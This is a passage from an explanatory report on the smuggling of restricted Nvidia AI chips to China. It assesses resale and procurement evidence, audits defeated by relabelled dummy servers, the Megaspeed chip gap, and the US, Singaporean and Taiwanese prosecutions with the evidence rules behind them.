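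Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tried a more systematic search. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, many with photographs. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged around 1,200 chips for listings of whole servers and 400 for individual cards. The report warns that these data are "patchy and likely unreliable".

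### How far to trust a listing

Investigators should check the stock figures against the cost of holding the goods. At $25,000 each, 1,200 chips would tie up $30 million, a lot for a marketplace trader. That number of chips is also far above the dozens a month that many sellers reported to the *Journal*. A few very large claims may have pulled up the average, or sellers may have advertised chips they planned to order only after a customer paid a deposit. A listing costs almost nothing to post, so an investigator should treat it as an offer to find chips unless the seller can produce them.

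Several traders may advertise the same chips. According to CNAS, most of the sellers whom journalists interviewed worked with multiple distributors. If one importer has 500 chips and four brokers each list them, the listings add up to 2,000. The *Journal*'s 70 distributors and the *Times*'s nearly 100 stores probably overlap too, so adding those counts would likely count some sellers twice.

Adding up the larger totals also risks double counting. The *Financial Times*'s $1 billion total already includes Gate of the Era's sales, and it may include some of the servers in the $2.5 billion US indictment, since the reporters often came across Supermicro products. Epoch AI notes that nobody can tell from the published evidence how large the overlap is.

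A photograph is stronger evidence than a stock figure, especially if it shows a serial number that a supplier can look up. Without a serial number, the photograph may show only that somebody once had such a server, because sellers can copy pictures from each other and a warehouse in Shenzhen may look much like one in Penang. Sales contracts give the parties, price and quantity, but the seller may never deliver. A matching bank transfer or tax invoice makes delivery much more likely.

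Anonymous brokers' accounts are the hardest to assess. Brokers may exaggerate to attract customers or withhold details for fear of US charges, and they can't be questioned in court unless they come forward. Still, others could confirm some of what they say. A broker who called himself William described a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, and said it was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation. If they did, Nvidia should have a record of the visit.

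Despite these weaknesses, the resale investigations are the best public sign that restricted chips have reached China in large numbers. CNAS counts six news outlets that independently reported large-scale smuggling. The reporters spoke to different traders in different years, so it is unlikely that all of them were deceived about the market's existence, though they could more easily have been wrong about its size.

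Public procurement documents are more reliable than resale evidence but cover much less of the trade. For the *New York Times* investigation, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 of them and found buyers on the Entity List, a US blacklist of foreign organisations, as well as state-affiliated universities. In a later study, it found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers had little reason to invent these purchases, and the documents name them, whereas most resale evidence identifies only a trader. But 56 chips is far fewer than a single large resale listing offers, and C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly.

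### Lawful purchases and rented chips

Some Chinese companies gain access to advanced chips without smuggling them. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Californian customers of Nvidia with Chinese owners. According to Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026), the reporters used dozens of corporate filings and court records. One customer, RiCloud AI, is a data-centre firm in San Jose with priority access to Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia classifies sales to RiCloud as domestic in its filings, but RiCloud's parent is a Chinese firm, Yuxing InfoTech.

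The other customer, Aivres, builds AI servers. According to ChinaTechNews.com's (2026) account of the findings, it changed its name after the United States blacklisted its parent company. A check of current names alone could therefore miss the connection. Some of the two firms' chips were then sold or leased to companies in Southeast Asia. The US government has not accused either firm of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026).

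The *Wall Street Journal* had already traced one of these routes in 2025. Aivres bought 32 server racks from Nvidia containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200), and the racks went to an Indonesian company. According to PC Gamer's summary, the chips then went to China. According to 3DTested, the Indonesian company operates them in Jakarta and a Shanghai startup, INF Tech, uses them remotely, which lawyers called completely legal. The second account fits the details better, since INF Tech could use the chips without moving them. If it is right, a count of hardware in China based on the first account would be about 2,300 chips too high.

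The law on purchases by Chinese-owned firms abroad has been less settled. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The New York Times that dropping the AI Diffusion Rule allowed Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to buy Nvidia's best chips legally (*Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*). The administration later clarified its rules, so the purchase date matters here too.

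Customs records would show nothing wrong with the Jakarta chips, which were shipped to Indonesia and stayed there. A sale to a firm in San Jose produces no export record. Payments may reveal the Chinese user in both situations, because somebody has to pay for the computing time, often every month. The provider's customer accounts would show how much of its income came from each company. A large advance from a Chinese customer shortly before the provider ordered its servers would suggest that it bought them for that customer.

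Rental payments can give a rough estimate of capacity, but the estimate is of little use without the contract price. The November 2026 licensing threshold for remote access is about 760 H100s. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, renting that many around the clock would cost about $1.1 million a month. An investigator who found monthly transfers of that size would have reason to ask whether the exporter needed a licence. At $3 an hour, however, the same sum would rent only about 510 chips, which is below the threshold.

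The payer's location can mislead too. If a Shanghai company pays through a subsidiary in Singapore, the Jakarta provider's bank will record a Singaporean payer, and the investigator will also have to trace the subsidiary's owners.

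## Checking that the chips are where the papers say

Purchase records and payments can lead an investigator to a building in Malaysia or Thailand, but someone has to go inside to see whether the chips are there. Server makers send auditors to check that customers have kept to their end-user statements. The US Commerce Department makes similar visits, which it calls end-use checks or post-shipment verifications.

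### How an audit works

An auditor should arrive with the supplier's list of what the customer bought. The list gives a serial number for each server and often for the chips inside. The auditor counts the servers, reads the number on each one and crosses it off. Any numbers left over belong to servers that the auditor hasn't found. The auditor should also ask about any server that isn't on the list, because the customer may have a second supplier.

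A sticker can be on the wrong machine, so the auditor should also switch some servers on. Running a standard calculation shows whether a machine works, and the speed of the calculation helps to tell an H100 from an older chip. Nvidia's data-centre chips store a serial number electronically, which management software can display. The auditor should bring a separate copy of that software, since the customer could have altered the one on the machine. The H100 and its successors allow a stronger test, in which the auditor sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, and a certificate from Nvidia ties the signature to that particular chip.

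A site's electricity supply limits how many servers it can run. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, and one with eight B200s about 14. If a site has a 20-megawatt supply and cooling takes a fifth of it, the site can run about 1,600 H100 servers at full load, so a customer's claim to be running 3,000 there at full load would be false. The supply doesn't limit how many servers a building can store, however. A large electricity bill is also weak evidence of AI chips, because bitcoin-mining machines use a lot of power too.

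### Company-1 and the dummy servers

In the largest American smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators prepared for audits by setting out thousands of fake servers. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, summarises the indictment. It names three men:

- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice-president of a US server maker
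- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer"

The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

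Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. They had executives at a Southeast Asian firm, called Company-1 in the indictment, order servers as if for the firm's own use. Many of the servers went from the United States to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

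As the orders increased, Supermicro's compliance staff grew suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space.

The leases were meant to explain where Company-1 would put so many machines. In a passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes, prosecutors say the company could neither store nor use them all. The roughly 80,000 chips that Epoch AI counts, half of them B200s, would fill 10,000 servers. Those servers would draw about 120 megawatts before cooling, roughly the average use of 100,000 American homes. Leases can be forged, but a site of that size also needs a very large grid connection, which an auditor could ask the local electricity company about without relying on Company-1.

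In August 2025 Supermicro's auditors went to inspect the stock. Prosecutors say that by then the real servers had gone to China and Company-1's storage sites held "dummies", non-working physical replicas. The Justice Department refers only to "thousands" of them. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at this company audit, which preceded the government inspection. The same article reports that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer.

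Even if all 2,107 servers had been real, they would have contained only about 16,900 chips, roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's total for Company-1's purchases. The auditors may have visited only some sites, and Company-1 may have bought some of the chips later. Either way, the auditors needed to compare the count with everything Company-1 had bought by that day. They should also have asked why the servers were idle. At $2 per chip per hour, 2,107 working H100 servers would earn about $800,000 a day in rent, so a cloud company has little reason to leave them in a warehouse.

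Some of the dummies were allegedly used again in December, when the Commerce Department came to inspect. On 18 December, the day before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker at work in a warehouse. They unboxed dummies and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Then they repacked everything in the manufacturer's boxes. EconoTimes reports that Sun allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at Company-1's law firm.

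### A guilty plea and a denial

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), he admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The March indictment charged each man with only the first three. EconoTimes reports that Sun's plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and that the judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

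Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, wrote in October that the court had postponed Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 because of a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro that might matter to his defence. By 1 December, EconoTimes was reporting that Liaw was due in court on 3 May 2027, which is probably the new trial date.

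Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive says the accused men deceived the company, and the company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Sun's plea leaves little doubt about his part. No jury has heard the case against Liaw, and the $2.5 billion and $510 million are still prosecutors' figures.

### Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips

Dummies make an audit count too high, but at Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose ownership C4ADS examined, the count was far lower than import records suggest. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes, while Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed-owned servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips across the company's sites. Epoch AI believes Megaspeed and Company-1 are different firms.

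The gap is about 50,000 chips, worth roughly $1.7 billion. Epoch AI assumes 80% of them are B200s, which gives the 50,000 chips about as much compute as 111,000 H100s. That is nearly 40% of the compute in its list of alleged diversions, so a national estimate depends heavily on where these chips are.

Nvidia says it found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). In these denials, neither company says where the other 50,000 chips are. The census could locate them, but Megaspeed is paying for it, so investigators would want the serial numbers and a chance to check some of the machines themselves.

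The official inquiries have been running for two years. In a joint statement of 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) set out the sequence:

- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation after noticing suspicious activity.
- In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, US agents and Singaporean police made an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, then the chief executive.
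- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The departments did not disclose what the agents found on site. As of 1 December 2026, Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges or court filings.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were, or would become, involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce did not claim in the rule that a diversion had occurred. The government can blacklist a company because of a risk, without the proof of an offence that a prosecutor would need.

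Singapore is investigating the narrower question of whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that the investigation was continuing. The authorities had already questioned Alice Huang and released her because they saw no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

### Why a gap is not a destination

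If both Megaspeed figures are right, Nvidia's staff did not record about 50,000 of the imported chips at the sites they checked. Smuggling to China is one of several possible explanations.

The import total runs to November 2025. If Nvidia made some of its visits earlier, any later deliveries would appear in the import records but not in the catalogue. Some chips may have been in a warehouse or a data centre that nobody visited. Megaspeed may also have imported equipment for other owners, which a catalogue of Megaspeed-owned machines would leave out. Or it may have resold chips to a customer in another country, with or without permission.

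The two figures may also be counts of different things. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks, and someone then converted those counts into a number of chips. Each B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, so counting the pieces would give twice the number of finished chips. With so many B200s, such a mistake could account for much of the gap.

Investigators can test each of these explanations against records. Delivery dates would show which chips arrived after a visit, and contracts would identify other owners. An unvisited data centre would have an address and an electricity bill. If Megaspeed couldn't produce such records for its own property, the innocent explanations would become much less likely, though investigators still wouldn't know which country the chips had gone to.

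To show that the chips are in China, investigators would need evidence such as a freight record to Hong Kong or a machine in Shenzhen with one of the missing serial numbers. If Nvidia recorded the serial numbers it saw during the audit, investigators could remove those from the full list of imports and look for the remaining 50,000 in repair requests and resellers' photographs.

In its model, Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Company-1 case went to China, because the indictment says most of them did. For Megaspeed, its estimated range for the amount that went to China starts at zero.

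### Which checks a label swap defeats

The alleged hair dryer trick works against an auditor who relies on serial number stickers. If a dummy server carries a real server's number, checking the stickers against the purchase list makes the deception more convincing, because every number matches.

| Check | Would a relabelled dummy pass? | What could still mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Counting boxes or servers | Yes | Empty boxes would pass too |
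| Comparing stickers with the purchase list | Yes | Copied or transferred stickers |
| Opening the case | Only if the replica has convincing parts inside | Broken or older chips |
| Switching the server on and running a test | No | A working server borrowed from another owner |
| Reading the chips' electronic numbers with the auditor's own software | No | Tampering with the numbers, unless the chip also signs a random number |
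| Comparing metered electricity with the claimed workload | No, if the servers are supposedly running | Other machines that use the same power |

An auditor can test a random sample of the 2,107 servers instead of switching them all on, which would be difficult in a warehouse without enough power or cooling. If half the servers are dummies, testing five gives a 97% chance of finding at least one. If only 5% are dummies, the auditor needs to test about 60 for a 95% chance. In both cases the auditor has to choose the servers, because a warehouse manager hiding dummies would choose ones that work.

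A surprise visit leaves less time to prepare dummies, though it doesn't reveal them by itself. In December 2025 the brokers allegedly changed the stickers the day before the inspection, so they must have known it was coming. Without warning, they would have had to keep thousands of relabelled dummies ready at all times. But surprise visits are hard to arrange abroad, because a US official generally needs the host government's agreement and a supplier has only the access its contract allows.

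Auditors should also visit all of a customer's sites on the same day if they can. Otherwise, the customer could show them the same 500 servers in Johor on Monday and in Bangkok on Thursday. Comparing the electronic serial numbers from the two sites would expose the repetition. But a successful audit is evidence only of where the servers were that day, and the customer could still ship them to China afterward. Auditors therefore need to return, or to use remote location checks between visits.

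A friendly auditor can defeat any check in the table by skipping it. Supermicro had a commercial interest in continuing to sell to Company-1, and Liaw, who allegedly helped arrange the fraud, sat on its board. An outside investigator should therefore ask for the auditors' photographs, test results and travel records as well as their report.

### A faked audit as evidence of intent

Export prosecutions often depend on what the accused knew. A broker whose servers end up in China can say that a customer lied to him. That defence is much harder to believe if he put real serial numbers on replicas the night before an inspection, because someone who thought the servers were still in the warehouse would have shown them to the inspectors. Deceiving an official can also be a separate offence, as in Sun's plea to conspiring to obstruct justice.

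A staged audit is strong evidence that the people who staged it knew the servers were missing and wanted to hide this. It is weaker evidence of where the servers went, because a company might also hide an unauthorised sale to a buyer in Dubai. In the Supermicro-linked case, the evidence about China comes from encrypted messages in which, prosecutors say, the defendants discussed the Chinese locations where the servers were to go.

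One person's deception doesn't show what others knew. Sun's conduct in the warehouse is little evidence of what Liaw knew unless messages or testimony connect the two, and it is no evidence of what the Chinese government knew. *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* (Mills, 2026) describes a separate case in which prosecutors in Taiwan allege a staged data-centre audit, and the same caution applies there.

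Dummies can also help investigators work out what is missing. To match the inspectors' list, each dummy must carry the serial number of a real server that Company-1 bought. If agents recorded those numbers, they have a list of machines that were not in the warehouse, and the supplier's files should show which chips each machine contained.

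## What criminal courts have accepted so far

No jury appears to have decided an AI chip smuggling case yet. The facts that courts have accepted come from guilty pleas, and most of the other defendants are still waiting for a trial. In early December 2026 the main cases stood as follows:

| Defendants | Charges | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global (Houston) | Smuggling and unlawful export activities | Pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025; sentencing set for 18 February 2026 |
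| Benlin Yuan (Houston) | Conspiracy under the Export Control Reform Act | Pleaded not guilty; judge postponed the trial in June 2026 |
| Fanyue Gong (Houston) | Conspiracy and smuggling | Pleaded not guilty; judge postponed the trial in June 2026 |
| Hon Ning Ho, Cham Li, Jing Chen and Brian Raymond (Tampa) | Conspiracy to export illegally; money laundering counts against Ho and Raymond | Arrested in November 2025 |
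| Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of ALX Solutions (Los Angeles) | Illegal export of AI chips | Arrested in August 2025 |
| Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English | Conspiracy to smuggle | Charged over orders that fell through |
| Ting-Wei Sun (Manhattan) | Three conspiracies and obstruction of justice | Pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026; sentencing on 8 September 2027 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw (Manhattan) | Three conspiracies | Pleaded not guilty; due in court on 3 May 2027 |
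| Ruei-Tsang Chang (Manhattan) | Three conspiracies | At large in Taiwan |
| Greg Lui (Los Angeles) | Three counts, including an export-control conspiracy | Arrested on 1 October 2026 |
| Three men in Singapore | Fraud on server suppliers | First charged in February 2025 |
| Nine people in Taiwan | Indictment over 130 servers | Indicted on 24 August 2026 |

An EconoTimes article of 1 December reviewed five of the American prosecutions. It mentions "judgments" and one decision that excluded key evidence, but does not identify the cases they came from. In American criminal cases a judgment can follow a guilty plea, so the word doesn't show that any of these cases went to trial.

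Hsu's sentencing may well have been postponed. Covering Katy News reports that he agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence in return. Judges often wait to sentence a cooperating defendant until he has testified, and the Houston trial had not begun by February.

### The trial that nearly started

The case against Yuan and Gong was due to go before a jury on 15 June 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) describes a pretrial dispute over internal records of President Trump's talks with Nvidia and China. Hours after the Justice Department published the charges, Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Lawyers for one of the two men argued that the records might help prove their client innocent.

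Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over White House records because he considered the president and the Justice Department part of the same prosecuting arm of government. He had indicated that he would dismiss the case if they didn't. Prosecutors answered that the records were privileged. The judge dropped the demand late on 15 June, in one paragraph at the end of an order delaying the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

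The defence argument looks weak because the alleged exports took place months before Trump's announcement, when the chips still needed a licence, so the men could not have relied on it. A jury would still need to hear what the rule was at the time. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors call a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain that the president's comments had not changed the rule.

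The dispute also shows a drawback of going to court. American prosecutors must give the defence any evidence they have that might help it, so a government with a secret source inside a Chinese data centre might prefer to drop a case rather than disclose what the source said.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

The Export Control Reform Act provides for up to 20 years in prison for anyone who "willfully" breaks, or attempts or conspires to break, the export rules. American courts usually treat an act as wilful if the person knew it was unlawful, even if they did not know which regulation it broke.

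The leading decision, *Bryan v. United States* (1998), is about guns, but its facts resemble those of a chip case. Sillasse Bryan used straw buyers to obtain pistols, promised them he would file off the serial numbers, and sold the guns in Brooklyn without a federal licence. Prosecutors had no evidence that he knew about the licensing law. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because his secrecy was good evidence that he knew he was doing something illegal. Prosecutors can make the same argument about someone who covers the word "Nvidia" with a sticker.

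An exporter who honestly misreads the performance threshold is not acting wilfully. The Commerce Department can still fine the exporter, because civil penalties under the Act don't require proof of intent. A supplier's past fine is therefore evidence that a shipment broke the rules, but not necessarily that the supplier planned to break them.

Prosecutors can charge conspiracy or attempt before the chips arrive, or even before they leave. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. Yuan's charge comes from the Act's own conspiracy provision, which Fox cites on the first page of the complaint. Gong's comes from the general federal conspiracy law, which also requires at least one member of the conspiracy to take a step towards the crime. Ordering the labels could be enough. An attempt requires a more substantial step, such as delivering disguised servers to a freight company.

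The second charge O'Neill lists against Gong is smuggling goods out of the United States. That offence covers people who hide or handle goods before export, knowing that someone plans to export them illegally. A warehouse worker who knew the plan could therefore be guilty even if agents seized all the goods at the loading dock.

Prosecutors don't have to prove that the goods arrived, but they do have to prove where the goods were meant to go. When most of these shipments left, a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore generally needed no licence. EconoTimes notes that in one Los Angeles case the papers naming those countries appeared valid on departure. The shipment was a crime only if its real destination was China, so prosecutors had to show where it was meant to go after the first country.

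The licence requirement that took effect on 19 November 2026 may let prosecutors convict a trader without finding out whether the chips went on to China. If a trader now ships H200s to an ordinary Malaysian buyer without a licence, that shipment is itself illegal, even if the chips never reach Shenzhen. The rule may therefore lead to more convictions but less courtroom evidence about China.

### How the records reach a jury

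American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that its contents are true. A Lenovo invoice is hearsay if a prosecutor uses it to show that Lenovo sold 60 baseboards, but courts usually admit it under an exception for business records. The company must make such records as a regular practice, and must have made this one at about the time of the sale, using information from someone who knew about the sale and whose job was to report it. The company's records keeper can certify all of this in writing, but the judge can still exclude the invoice if the defence shows that it is untrustworthy.

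The business records exception doesn't make everything in a supplier's file admissible as proof of what it states. An end-user statement comes from the buyer, who has no duty to the supplier's business to report accurately. This rarely matters in a smuggling trial, because prosecutors use the statement to show that the buyer lied. Similarly, they would offer the packing list for 85 "PCIE Modules" as a false description. But an accuser trying to count a state's compute would need at least the quantity on that list to be true, and might need a witness who had counted the items in the boxes.

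Judges are also wary of records a company makes with a court case in mind. A routine stock count at a warehouse fits the business records exception well. A report a supplier commissions after suspecting fraud is more open to challenge, since the supplier may want to protect itself. Prosecutors can avoid much of the argument by calling the auditor to testify.

A separate federal law lets prosecutors use a certificate from a foreign company's records keeper for records from abroad. The signer must face criminal punishment at home if the certificate is false. This works for a cooperative bank in Singapore, but a freight company in Shenzhen has little reason to sign.

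Courts can admit foreign customs records as public records if the foreign government certifies them. But the Constitution gives a defendant the right to question witnesses against him, and the Supreme Court has applied that right to official statements written for use at a trial. Suppose the FBI wants to prove that 50 servers left Penang. An extract from the port's ordinary customs database would probably be admissible with a certificate. If a Malaysian official instead wrote a letter saying he had looked into the matter and the servers had left, he would probably have to come to court to testify.

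Prosecutors also rely on private messages. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested* says agents searched the ALX Solutions office and seized Geng's and Yang's phones, which contained messages about shipping chips to China through Malaysia to evade US law. If prosecutors prove who wrote them, such messages establish both the intended destination and the writers' knowledge.

A defendant's own messages are admissible against him. An alleged partner's messages are also admissible against the defendant if the judge finds it more likely than not that the two belonged to the same conspiracy and that the partner wrote the messages during the conspiracy and to advance it. English's text to Kelly about having faked the company details would probably be admissible against Kelly, since the two were discussing what to send the supplier. Prosecutors could use Cham Li's boast about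 his father's work for the Communist Party against Li, but using it against his co-defendants is more doubtful, because they could object that it did nothing to advance the conspiracy.

### What a guilty plea settles

An American judge must find that facts support each part of the offence before accepting a guilty plea. The plea then settles those facts against the person who made it. Sun's plea establishes that he conspired to break the export controls and to obstruct justice, but not that Liaw did. Prosecutors generally can't read Sun's courtroom confession to Liaw's jury unless Sun testifies and Liaw's lawyers can question him.

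A plea also leaves open many facts that the offence doesn't require. Hsu could plead guilty to smuggling without admitting to a particular number of chips. If his plea deal contains a number, it deserves some weight because he accepted it against his own interest, but both sides negotiated the deal and no jury tested the number.

The sentencing rules don't require anyone to settle the number of chips either. The federal guidelines for export offences have long based the starting point on the kind of control the defendant evaded, with the volume of goods as a further consideration. Someone who smuggled 1,700 chips may therefore have the same starting point as someone who smuggled 2,200, though the difference is what matters for estimating China's compute.

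The export violation Hsu admitted was probably an offence such as filing false export information, rather than a violation of the Export Control Reform Act. Covering Katy News reports maximum sentences of ten years for smuggling and five for the export violation, far below the 20 years the Act allows. An exporter can commit the false-filing offence by describing GPUs to the government as something else, wherever the GPUs go afterwards.

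### Why prosecutors want insiders

The judge will sentence Sun four months after Liaw's May court date and should know by then how useful Sun's promised testimony has been. Patel points out that Sun's plea could help the government build a case on testimony as well as documents.

Testimony can connect records that look unrelated. A person who was in the group chat can tell the jury who used which nickname, what a code word meant and which shipment a message referred to. In the Supermicro-linked case, Sun can say who asked him to move the stickers, which a video of him moving them doesn't show. Prosecutors can then look for a phone call or payment on the same day.

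The defence will argue that the witness has an obvious reason to please the government. Jurors can give that motive less weight when a bank record or message supports his account, particularly if he described it before seeing it. When he reports a private conversation, they have less evidence to check his account against. The same caution would apply to a former data-centre manager who told a foreign government about hidden chips in return for asylum.

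### Singapore, Taiwan and Malaysia

Singapore treated its best-known case as fraud. Prosecutors first charged three men in February 2025, alleging that they had deceived suppliers about who would use Dell and Supermicro servers. The transactions totalled $390 million. The investigation began with an anonymous tip. Fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison in Singapore, the same maximum as a wilful breach of the American export rules.

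Singapore's government has said that it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but that it won't let companies use deception to get around them. Prosecutors therefore have to prove that the accused made a false statement to a supplier and meant to deceive it, but not that any server reached China. In March 2025 K. Shanmugam, then the home affairs and law minister, said that the servers in the case had gone to Malaysia and that the authorities did not yet know for certain whether they had stayed there.

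A conviction on those charges would establish that the stated end user was false, but it might not identify the real one. For example, if a buyer told Dell that its own staff would use 100 servers, then sold them to a stranger in Johor the next day, the buyer would have lied to Dell no matter where the stranger sent the servers.

Taiwan's Keelung District Prosecutors Office has made a more specific allegation about the destination. According to EconoTimes, its indictment alleges that 74 of 130 servers with B300s, a successor to the B200, entered China. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 592 chips. The partial count suggests that prosecutors traced individual servers or consignments, since they would probably have claimed all 130 if they had only the purchase order.

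Breaking American export rules is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors in Keelung need an offence under Taiwanese law, such as making false entries in business documents or exporting controlled technology without a Taiwanese permit. The arrival of the 74 servers would be evidence that the papers were untrue in a false-documents case, while the destination could be part of the offence itself in an export case.

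Judges in Singapore and Taiwan usually give written reasons for their decisions, whereas an American jury announces only "guilty" or "not guilty" on each count. If the Keelung court accepts that 74 servers entered China, its judgment may explain which records persuaded it. Later investigators could check that reasoning, which might make the judgment more useful to them than a conviction in a much larger American case.

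Malaysia appears in more of these cases than any other transit country, but it first responded with inquiries and new rules. After the Singapore charges, Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the government would act against any Malaysian companies it found had taken part. In June the trade ministry was checking whether a Chinese company had broken Malaysian law by using servers in the country to train AI models. The company's engineers had reportedly flown in with suitcases of hard drives. Malaysia had announced no charges in either matter by mid-2025.

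Part of the reason may be that Malaysia did not require a permit to export American high-performance AI chips, or to move them through the country, until July 2025. Anyone planning such a shipment must now notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The permit rule gives Malaysian prosecutors an offence to charge and should also create records of the onward journey, which American records usually don't cover.

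### Asking another country for evidence

Agents from different countries can share information informally, as American and Singaporean officers did when they visited Megaspeed together. But prosecutors who want bank files for use in court usually have to make a formal request for mutual legal assistance. The other country may refuse if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law. A request that describes only a breach of American export controls could fail for that reason. One that describes lies to a supplier has a better chance, because nearly every country punishes fraud.

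Requests to China for evidence face further obstacles. A 2018 Chinese law forbids people and organisations in the country to give evidence to foreign criminal investigators without the government's approval. Hong Kong suspended its legal assistance agreement with the United States in 2020. Many of the payments and shipments in these cases pass through Hong Kong, so the records that would best confirm that chips arrived are among the hardest to obtain.

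American prosecutors can sometimes put pressure on the banks instead. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records in an investigation of North Korean sanctions evasion. Such pressure works best on banks that need access to the dollar system, while a small freight company with no American business would lose much less by refusing.

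Taiwan's help in the Manhattan case has been uneven. EconoTimes reports that two of Sun's accounts at Taishin Bank, a Taiwanese bank, are frozen, which can preserve money and a record of transfers. But Chang, the only person who can tell a court what he knew, remains in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

Many legal assistance treaties restrict the use of evidence to the case named in the request. If Singapore supplied a bank statement for a smuggling trial, the United States might have to ask again before using it to accuse China of breaking a compute treaty. Singapore could reasonably help convict a trader but refuse the second request to avoid taking sides between two great powers.

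### How the charge limits the proof

These differences decide how much of a chip's journey a court ever examines:

| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove about the journey |
|---|---|
| Unlicensed export to China (United States) | The chips left the country, and their real destination was China |
| Conspiracy to export to China (United States) | The defendants agreed to send them there |
| Filing false export information (United States) | The exporter knowingly misstated something, such as the contents |
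| Sending money to promote smuggling (United States) | The money entered or left the country, and was meant to further the crime |
| Fraud on a supplier (Singapore) | The buyer lied about the end user |

Prosecutors tend to choose charges that they can prove with the evidence available. 256 Today's *Huntsville man arrested in scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* lists two completed export violations and money laundering counts against Raymond, the Alabama distributor in the Janford case. Each count of either kind carries up to 20 years in prison. If jurors doubted that the 400 A100s had reached China but accepted that the wire transfers were meant to pay for smuggling, they could convict him on the money laundering counts alone. A newspaper might then wrongly report that a court had confirmed the smuggling of 400 chips.

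An analyst should read the counts and the agreed facts before adding a conviction to an estimate. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the first of Lui's three counts is conspiracy. If a jury convicts him of that count alone, the verdict will establish that he agreed to export servers illegally, but not that all $300 million worth arrived.

### The Huawei verdict

The best recent example of a contested trial over a Chinese company's hidden dealings is the case against Huawei, which concerns telecoms equipment. On 24 November 2026 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted the company on 10 of 12 counts (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). No individual was on trial. Huawei will appeal, and the judge is due to sentence it in September 2027.

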